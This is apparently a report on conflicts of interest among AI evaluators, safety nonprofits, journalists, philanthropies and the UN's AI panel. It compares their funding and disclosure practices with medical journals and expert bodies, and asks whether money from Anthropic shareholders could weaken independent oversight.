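Epoch says that it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that it seeks full editorial control over work it can publish. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, reasoning that these shares would gain value in the scenarios where its research matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in an industry whose progress it measures. Epoch has chosen to keep the shares and disclose them. It also sells research to investors, including Bridgewater and Sequoia.

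### Fees with conditions

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help people do dangerous biological work, and it has assessed several OpenAI models before their release. It asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and refuses payment from others. In every public report, SecureBio states whether it was paid. It does not accept funding that depends on the results or let developers control its research.

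SecureBio's other rules limit a developer's influence over the findings. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own report. The developer sees a draft and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result because it is unflattering. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission affects the conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. Epoch lacked that protection when OpenAI announced o3's score.

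SecureBio presents many of these practices as its way of meeting AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Under the standard, as SecureBio restates it, evaluators should obtain enough access, minimise conflicts of interest, keep control of their analysis, describe their methods openly and protect sensitive information. The research lab Transluce hosted the forum's public launch in San Diego, with speakers from RAND, SecureBio, METR and other evaluators, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR says in *Careers* that it contributed to the standard.

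SecureBio takes some fees from developers, while METR takes none. If both comply with AEF-1, as SecureBio's account implies, the standard must allow evaluators to charge the companies they test. AEF-1 offers a way to manage that conflict of interest, but the evaluators it is meant to restrain wrote it themselves.

A group can also cap the money it takes from developers so that it doesn't depend on them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, limits its income from for-profit developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The limit also covers income from charities that act on a developer's behalf. FAR.AI promises to publish the actual percentage and to state in its papers when paid consulting informed them.

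Even with the cap, FAR.AI often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models, because it signs confidentiality agreements with clients. It refuses agreements that would stop it from discussing models already on the market, but the unreleased models may be more urgent for legislators.

The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, civil society groups and universities, uses a different safeguard. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave it multi-year grants in its early years. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, it treats its main corporate funding as general support so that no company can buy influence over a particular programme. This protects individual projects better than it protects the organisation, because a company that disliked the Partnership's work as a whole could still decline to renew its funding.

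### Groups without a published rule

In March 2026 Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from AI developers' employees. FAR.AI's transparency page still has none. The group's 10 per cent cap applies to companies, so an engineer's personal donation of $5 million would not count towards it.

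MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a general conflict of interest policy and the institute's largest contributors. MIRI's donation page invites supporters to check whether their employer will match a gift, so MIRI could receive money from an AI developer that matches an employee's donation. Few people would suspect MIRI of working for AI developers, because it wants much tighter limits on AI than most of them do. A written rule would still help it decide whether to accept developers' money before a large donation arrived.

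### Journalists paid by philanthropies

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to cover AI at outlets such as Time, Bloomberg and The Guardian, and it publishes Transformer. It refuses corporate contributions from frontier AI developers and "currently" refuses personal donations from their employees, according to the policy Transformer quotes. It also refuses anonymous donations above $10,000, according to its fundraising page.

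These refusals leave Tarbell more dependent on funders who worry about AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists funders including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The absence of AI company money would do little to reassure a reader who suspects the press of hostility to those companies.

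In 2025, OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the author of an NBC News story, but not about the reporting itself. NBC had reported that the company sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tarbell was paying the author, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was partly funding Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure after the complaint, Tani (2025) reported for Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

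Tarbell says that it never directs coverage and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. It also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI rather than their ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, including some critical of Anthropic and some positive about AI, but he still advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. An expert on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

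NBC could have avoided the dispute with one sentence of disclosure in the original story. Tarbell already named its funders, but a reader of NBC's website had no reason to look up who paid the reporter, let alone who paid Tarbell.

Transformer has stricter rules for its own staff. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to write about its competitors if the article discloses the tie. Staff may not own AI-related funds or individual shares in companies that Transformer covers. They do not have to disclose friendships, which is a large exemption because the field is so small.

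### Open Philanthropy and staff relationships

When Open Philanthropy explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also disclosed that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband, works.

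Five months after that disclosure, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important for understanding a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. A year earlier, it had already stopped writing in detail about most grants by default, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*.

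Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out every grant that involved a personal tie, because it believed it would lose some of its best opportunities. In a small field, the person who best understands a laboratory's work may well have a friend there. Staff still had to disclose their relationships to the people who approved grants.

Critics within effective altruism replied that a case like the OpenAI grant could now go unmentioned. Some also wanted staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision, as some other foundations require. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish a junior employee's romantic relationships, but a much weaker one when the head of a foundation has a close family tie to the recipient of $30 million. Open Philanthropy could have kept public disclosure for senior staff and large grants. Its policy does allow exceptions where Open Philanthropy itself decides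 that publication would help other donors.

The internal rules are more substantial than critics sometimes suggest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle any conflict, such as by telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator recuse themselves. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

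Coefficient also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. The *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* from when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy had no section on boards.

Coefficient publishes its conflict-of-interest rules but not the number of recusals or which grants went ahead despite a close tie, so outsiders cannot tell how often either happens. Even if a grantee such as Epoch lists every dollar it receives from Coefficient, its readers won't know whether the person who recommended the grant is a friend of the person who asked for it.

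### What each choice costs

Refusing AI companies' money is expensive for evaluators because they hire from the same small pool of researchers as the companies they assess. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially given the salaries that AI companies were offering. Accepting the money is also risky, because many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the developers they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Disclosing funding costs the least money, but it gives critics information they can use against the organization.

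| Choice | Group | Terms | Likely cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | METR | No money from developers or their employees, but accepts free tokens | Fewer donors who understand the work, and less money to match developers' salaries |
| Refuses | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No money from developers or, for now, their employees; no anonymous gifts above $10,000 | Heavier reliance on donors who worry about AI |
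| Caps | FAR.AI | At most 10 per cent of revenue from developers, and publishes the share | Lost contracts above the cap, and silence about some tests |
| Discloses | Epoch AI | Names developers that pay it, without amounts | Suspicion about the size of the contracts |
| Discloses | SecureBio | States in each public report whether the developer paid | Doubts about the reports it was paid for |
| Discloses | Partnership on AI | Lists corporate funders, whose main gifts are for general support | A reputation for closeness to industry |
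| Discloses internally | Coefficient Giving | Tells grant approvers about staff relationships, but not usually the public | Outsiders must take its fairness on trust |

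## How do science journals and expert panels handle conflicts of interest?

Most AI policy groups decide for themselves what to disclose about their funding, much as medical researchers once did. After drug and tobacco money distorted a good deal of published research, journals, governments and expert committees wrote conflict-of-interest rules, and outsiders can partly check whether people follow them. A new United Nations panel on AI now faces questions that these older bodies faced years ago.

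### How much difference a sponsor makes

American cigarette companies set up a research committee in 1954 and paid scientists for decades as part of an effort to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of research on passive smoking in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The quality of the reviews did not explain the gap.

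The funding effect is the tendency of studies to favor whoever paid for them. The best-known estimate for medicine comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared studies paid for by the maker of a drug or device with studies paid for by others.

| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio, manufacturer-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
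|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than other studies did. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to be useful.

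Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the ratios alone cannot prove that money changed the results. A company may simply pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. It may also compare its drug with a weak rival, leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or describe a modest result generously. The table's final row fits the last of these explanations. Manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would miss much of the problem.

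*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined company-sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotics and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of them. Rival companies sometimes test the same drugs against each other, and the three drugs in the title cannot all be better than one another, so promising drugs can't fully explain the sponsors' favourable results.

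This means that "look at the work and ignore the money" is poor advice, even in a field where the work consists of controlled trials with published methods. It does not show that any particular sponsored study is wrong.

### What authors declare and what companies report

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a disclosure form that many medical journals use. Authors list all support for the paper itself, with no time limit. They also list relationships from the previous 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, payments for lectures and expert testimony, travel, patents, shares, and paid or unpaid roles on boards or in advocacy groups. Under the form's instructions, authors should disclose a relationship when in doubt, and doing so does not necessarily indicate bias.

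The form covers relationships with any outside party, for-profit or nonprofit, whose interests the paper might affect. An author writing about high blood pressure should declare ties to every company that makes drugs for it, even if the paper never mentions those drugs. By the same standard, an analyst writing about an AI licensing bill would declare a consulting fee from a developer, a grant from a philanthropy and an unpaid seat on a campaign group's board.

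The ICMJE form depends on the author's honesty. In 2010, Congress added an independent check by requiring makers of drugs and devices covered by Medicare or Medicaid to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, from research funding to lunches, along with doctors' ownership stakes. The government publishes these reports in a public database called Open Payments, after doctors have had a chance to dispute them.

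In 2018, Ornstein and Thomas reported in *Top Cancer Researcher Fails to Disclose Corporate Financial Ties in Major Research Journals* (ProPublica and The New York Times) that José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had left industry ties out of dozens of articles. They used the database to check his payments and found that companies had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million in about four years. He resigned within days.

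A reporter could not repeat that exercise for AI policy. No US database lists what AI developers pay to academics and think tank analysts, so an analyst who leaves a fee out of a paper will probably not be caught. Even a database like Open Payments would miss some funding, since Open Payments leaves out foundations and other donors that make no medical products.

### Conflicts and convictions on expert committees

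The National Academies, whose medical committee supplied the definition of a conflict of interest used here, apply a stricter test when choosing members for their own advisory committees. Someone has a disqualifying conflict if they hold an interest that could significantly impair their objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The Academies will appoint such a person only if they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

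They treat convictions differently from financial interests. Their committee policy defines "bias" as a point of view that someone holds for intellectual reasons or through close association with a group. Such a bias does not normally disqualify anyone, though their medical committee used the same word to mean judgement that has already gone wrong. Under the committee policy, an economist who has argued for AI licensing for ten years could serve, ideally alongside one who has argued against it, but an economist who owned shares in a company that would sell the licensing tests normally could not.

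These rules apply to committee members and do little about conflicts of interest created by the institution's own donors. *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (Jewett, 2023, The New York Times) reported that the Academies had accepted roughly $19 million from members of the family that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, while advising the government on opioids. A think tank that vets each analyst for conflicts of interest but depends on one philanthropy would have the same gap.

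Other expert bodies differ mostly in who can see their experts' declarations of interest. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) has experts disclose their interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects declarations in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them.

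The EMA also restricts what experts may do based on how direct and recent their declared interests are. Current employees of drug companies cannot sit on its committees.

An organisation that collects declarations of interest but doesn't publish them can invite suspicion, as WHO did with its guidance on stockpiling flu drugs. Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the BMJ in 2010, reported that experts who helped to write the guidance had taken money from the drugs' makers. The experts had declared some of these ties in journals, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. Governments had spent heavily on the drugs by then, and critics could present ordinary consulting fees as a secret.

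The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, more than twenty years after its founding. A review by the world's science academies had urged it to do so in 2010, when its chair faced accusations about his business ties. Like the National Academies' policy, the IPCC's treats a strongly held view as something to balance within an author team. Scientists who believe that emissions should fall, and who would gain nothing personally if they did, have no conflict of interest under this policy.

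### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

Diplomats strengthened the disclosure rule for the UN's scientific panel on AI during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and members to keep doing so after appointment. But it does not provide for anyone outside the UN to see the declarations. It is more explicit about donations,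 calling for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency".

The jobs of the UN AI panel's members are public. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counted four members whose main employer is a large American technology company. Judging by the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page, they appear to work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Others have founded AI companies, and one is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Under the EMA's rules, people in comparable jobs at drug companies could not serve. The UN may have good reasons to be more lenient, because much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside companies, and a panel without it could easily misjudge what the systems can do. But the page does not list members' shareholdings, consulting fees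 or research grants, which are harder to discover than an employer.

Governments also questioned how the UN picked the panel. The United States complained of a "non-transparent" selection, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Published declarations of interests would have given both governments specific information to debate.

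#### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July 2026, about three months after it first met. The report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund is one of the Omidyar philanthropies, which have also funded the advocacy group Encode AI. The panel's secretariat thanks the donors, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

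Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, noted that the report does not give amounts, separate money from in-kind help, mention any conditions on the gifts, or include declarations of the members' interests. They stressed that these omissions are "not evidence of capture", but wanted the UN to publish the details and set up a committee to handle conflicts.

The amounts matter because a donor that paid for one meeting has much less influence than one that paid most of the bills. Readers of the July report cannot tell which kind of donor the Omidyar Network Fund was. Naming donors without giving amounts is hardly "full transparency", though the UN could argue that it satisfies the resolution, which calls for contributions to be made public but does not mention sums.

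The panel relies instead on a promise from its members, who are UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This would stop a company from telling its employee on the panel what to write. It does nothing about a member whose shares would lose value if governments took the report's warnings seriously, because that member has a reason to soften the warnings without being told to.

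Tucker and colleagues also questioned the content. The report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies on developers' benchmark scores and on what Tucker and colleagues call "developer-adjacent" evidence. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can finish doubles every few months. The label "developer-adjacent" looks too broad, because the best-known estimate of this kind comes from METR, which refuses money from developers, although it uses their models for free. Their other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the report gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to everyday harms. This emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, and the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt these members' integrity.

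Their short opinion article in Tech Policy Press ends by disclosing that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The UN report gave readers less information about the ties of the panel's members.

#### The Byline Times investigation

The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation.

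Ties like these are easy to find in a field with so few funders. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which tries to design safer AI systems, started in 2025 with funding from backers including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Both had financed AI developers, Tallinn as an investor in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy through its 2017 grant to OpenAI. This doesn't prove that the money influenced the report, but people who suspect the panel of going easy on AI companies could object to these donors. So could people who suspect it of exaggerating the danger, since the same donors pay for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk.

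The UN had a process for handling such ties. According to its FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Kahl (2026) writes in the newsletter essay *One Expert, Many Seats* that UN officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where they thought it necessary. If so, an acknowledged conflict may show that the process worked, because its purpose was to find conflicts. But the UN repeated a mistake WHO had made with its flu guidance. It published neither the declarations nor the recusals in its July report or on its members' page, so journalists were able to present the ties as a discovery.

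At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member governments adopts the conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the UN's AI panel and left them to its co-chairs and vice-chairs. This keeps governments at a distance, but it also means that the panel's leaders help write the rules on their own conflicts of interest.

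Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own bureaucracy, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which also has members from two other UN agencies, and the panel's report lists two of its staff under "Fundraising & Logistics". The staff who help draft and edit the report answer to the panel on its content.

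### Two other expert bodies on AI

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, grew out of the British government's 2023 AI summit. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, which covered the first editions, gave the chair the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The chair's interests therefore matter more than those of one member among 40.

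Kahl describes how the British government handled conflicts of interest. In April 2025, the government announced that it would give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, to employ the report's writers and researchers. Officials prepared the conflicts assessment required by procurement law. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment, a minister answered that the law only requires the government to confirm that it exists.

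A second case involves the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and the programme awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project he leads. The government told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which addresses the most obvious concern, but it did not answer a question about which interests board members had declared and whether any had recused themselves. Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions rather than allegations against Bengio.

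The UK government has been more open about another adviser, Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired its AI Safety Institute. It published a list of his outside jobs and company directorships, and said that he and the department's most senior official had agreed on measures to manage potential conflicts of interest. Publishing a similar page for the chair of an international report would not have been difficult.

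The European Union has the strictest rules of the three. Article 68 of its AI Act requires the experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce the Act to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must also draw up a public declaration of interests. Bengio belongs to this panel too, according to Kahl, so his declaration must be public. The UN also requires a declaration from him as co-chair of its own panel, but does not promise to publish it.

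| Body | Who sees members' declarations | May someone with a direct financial interest serve? |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Academies staff, though the public learns of conflicts judged unavoidable | Only if the conflict is unavoidable |
| EMA | Everyone | Not current drug company employees |
| WHO | WHO officials, before meetings and reports | Depends on WHO's assessment |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | Only in exceptional cases |
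| EU scientific panel on AI | Everyone | Not if it makes them dependent on an AI provider |
| UN panel on AI | UN officials | Yes, with safeguards where officials see a need |

### Ties in AI research papers

All these panels summarise other people's research, which may have its own conflicts of interest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities and found that 58 per cent of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) studied 78,187 papers on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that the industry's presence among authors grew by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022.

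Neither figure measures concealment. An author who lists Google as an employer on a paper has disclosed the tie, and a professor with an old Google grant may have had no reason to mention it in a later paper on another subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring concealment in a neighbouring field, in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. About half of the papers they examined from leading journals had industry ties that the authors should have disclosed, and most of those ties did not appear in the papers. They also found undisclosed ties among reviewers and editors. Social media research depends on companies for data, much as AI research depends on them for models and computing power, so a similar rate in AI would not be surprising.

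AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, which adopted disclosure rules later than medical journals. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to disclose their funding and any competing financial interests. The organisers cannot easily detect omissions because they have no counterpart to Open Payments.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

It would be pointless to bar advocates for having a position, because they do not promise disinterested findings as a medical journal does. The National Academies and the IPCC can tolerate strong views on a committee because someone chooses all its members and can balance them. Nobody balances the groups that brief a senator in this way, and several of them may share a funder.

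Philanthropists also differ from drug companies because they often have aims but no product to sell. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that beliefs and professional commitments should not count as conflicts of interest, because everyone has them, nobody can give them up the way they can sell shares, and treating them like financial interests draws attention away from the financial ones. On this view, a foundation's fear of an AI catastrophe is not a conflict of interest, unlike a chip company's fear of export controls.

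The argument is persuasive about the funder but less so about the people it pays. An analyst who depends on a foundation for next year's salary has a financial interest in pleasing it, whatever its motives. Some funders in this field, including Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, also have AI investments.

Researchers can also measure the funding effect in medicine because it has thousands of trials with comparable outcomes, many funded by governments with no stake in the drug. AI policy papers seldom study the same question in the same way, and few of their funders are indifferent to the answer. A researcher who found that Coefficient's grantees favour regulation more often than other think tanks would not know whether the grants had changed their views or Coefficient had chosen groups that already agreed with it. Lundh and colleagues' ratios are therefore a good reason to ask who paid for a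 policy paper, but nobody can use them to estimate how much the funding changed its conclusions.

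## Can groups that judge AI companies take money made at those companies?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety has so far come from a fortune made at Facebook. From 2027, much of it could come from Anthropic employees who own shares in the company. They are likely to support some groups that test Anthropic's models, review its safety claims or press for laws it would have to obey. These groups could come to depend on Anthropic's shareholders even if Anthropic itself never paid them.

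### How much money is coming

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a public offering at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out three routes by which the new wealth could reach charities, using estimates by the news site TechCrunch and the Associated Press. The table recalculates those estimates at two share prices, the offer price and the price of about $120 on 4 December implied by Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

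| Route | At $83 a share | At $120 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112bn | $162bn | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus Anthropic's matching gifts | $66bn | $96bn | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $102bn | No timetable yet |

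The founders' pledge is the largest sum and the least certain. Anthropic describes the pledges in its share-sale filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money. About half of the staff take part in the employee scheme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

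Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so an evaluator that accepted a grant from it would be taking money from the company.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure is based on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that donors would spend 10 per cent of that each year. Berger said this would equal four or five Gates Foundations but make up less than a tenth of all American giving.

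In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Berger rounded the assets up to $400 billion. He thought 10 per cent, or $40 billion, was a reasonable guess but called both numbers highly uncertain, because they depend on the share values of two volatile companies. Reich replied that rich people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. The 5 per cent minimum for private foundations would yield $20 billion. Reich also said $40 billion might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the economy within ten years have little reason to wait.

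These projections cover every cause, and a lot of the money may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field. Three per cent of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion a year, more than three times what Coefficient spent on AI in 2025.

### How gifts could weaken oversight without bad faith

Critics, several of them within effective altruism, fear that this money will make the field more lenient towards the companies it came from. Their argument holds even if every donor and grantee is sincere.

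1. Donors keep an interest in the company. A co-founder who gives away 80 per cent of their shares would still own about $4 billion worth on average, at the offer price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still help decide how the founders use their controlling vote. Even an employee who donates every share may want the price to stay high, because colleagues' gifts to the same charities depend on it.
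2. Donors support work that they understand and approve of. Someone who learned about AI safety at Anthropic will probably value the kinds of safety work that Anthropic does, such as tests that feed into its own policies.
3. Groups that need money learn what donors like. A director who hopes for a grant next year may postpone a paper that calls for a halt to training larger models, or soften its conclusion, without anyone asking.
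4. Groups that would constrain the donors' company receive less. They stay small while the others hire staff and meet legislators.

When some groups grow faster than others, what legislators hear can change even if no group softens its position. Suppose ten groups have $1 million each, and five of them want binding limits on developers. If new donors give $20 million to the other five, the share of the field's money held by groups that want limits falls from half to a sixth.

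Transformer expected little Anthropic money to reach MIRI, Evitable or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. It quoted a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead have thought that PauseAI's methods would not work, and outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

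The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review developers' safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers. A reviewer could therefore get most of its budget from Anthropic shareholders without owning any shares itself.

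### The case for taking the money

Prospective donors disagree widely about AI policy. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on how this wealth could change American politics, describes some who would nationalise the leading companies and others who would trust them as responsible stewards. They include both Republicans and Democrats. Donors with such different views are unlikely to all withhold money from the same groups.

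Donors who disagree with each other could still end up paying for the same few campaigns in Washington. Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations there, and argues that the largest attract even more money because they have the best connections and track records. He wants existing philanthropies to help start a wider range of groups before the new donors can sell their shares.

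Many AI company employees also want the government to restrain their employers. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow the two companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a site hostile to effective altruism. Transformer reported that by March, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. The four included Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers.

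This is good evidence against the crude version of the critics' argument, that shareholders only protect the share price. It answers the concern about donors' outlook less well, because an Anthropic employee can sincerely want strict regulation and still prefer the kind that Anthropic could accept, especially if it also binds competitors.

Groups can also look for money elsewhere. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as Coefficient. Roughly half of the expected wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions but whose fortune is a stake in OpenAI. A group that reviews only Anthropic could reduce its dependence by turning to the foundation, but a group that wants to slow both companies would gain much less independence.

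Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's money, were early investors in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The transfer removes the prospect of private gain, but the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake, so outsiders cannot tell who benefits when Anthropic's shares rise.

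Refusing the money also has drawbacks. METR and the Tarbell Center turn down gifts from developers' employees, but both have other large donors. A smaller group that refused such gifts might have to close. If careful groups refuse and careless ones accept, the new wealth will mostly fund the careless ones. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic staff spending money to improve their own industry, but he also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky.

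The answer depends largely on what the group produces. A laboratory that publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models can take Anthropic donors' money fairly safely, because other researchers can rerun the experiments. The risk is greater for an evaluator that gives a verdict on Anthropic's unreleased model, because few people can repeat the test and readers who doubt the evaluator's independence will have little use for its verdict.

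### What evidence would settle the dispute

The two sides expect different things to happen over the next few years, so researchers could test their claims.

| What to compare | If the gifts weaken oversight | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Funding growth of groups that want binding limits and of other AI safety groups | Groups that want limits grow more slowly | Both grow at similar rates |
| Reports on the same Anthropic model by evaluators with and without Anthropic donors | Evaluators with such donors are consistently milder | No consistent difference |
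| One group's work before and after its first large gift from Anthropic staff | Fewer or gentler criticisms of Anthropic | No change beyond what the models' behaviour explains |

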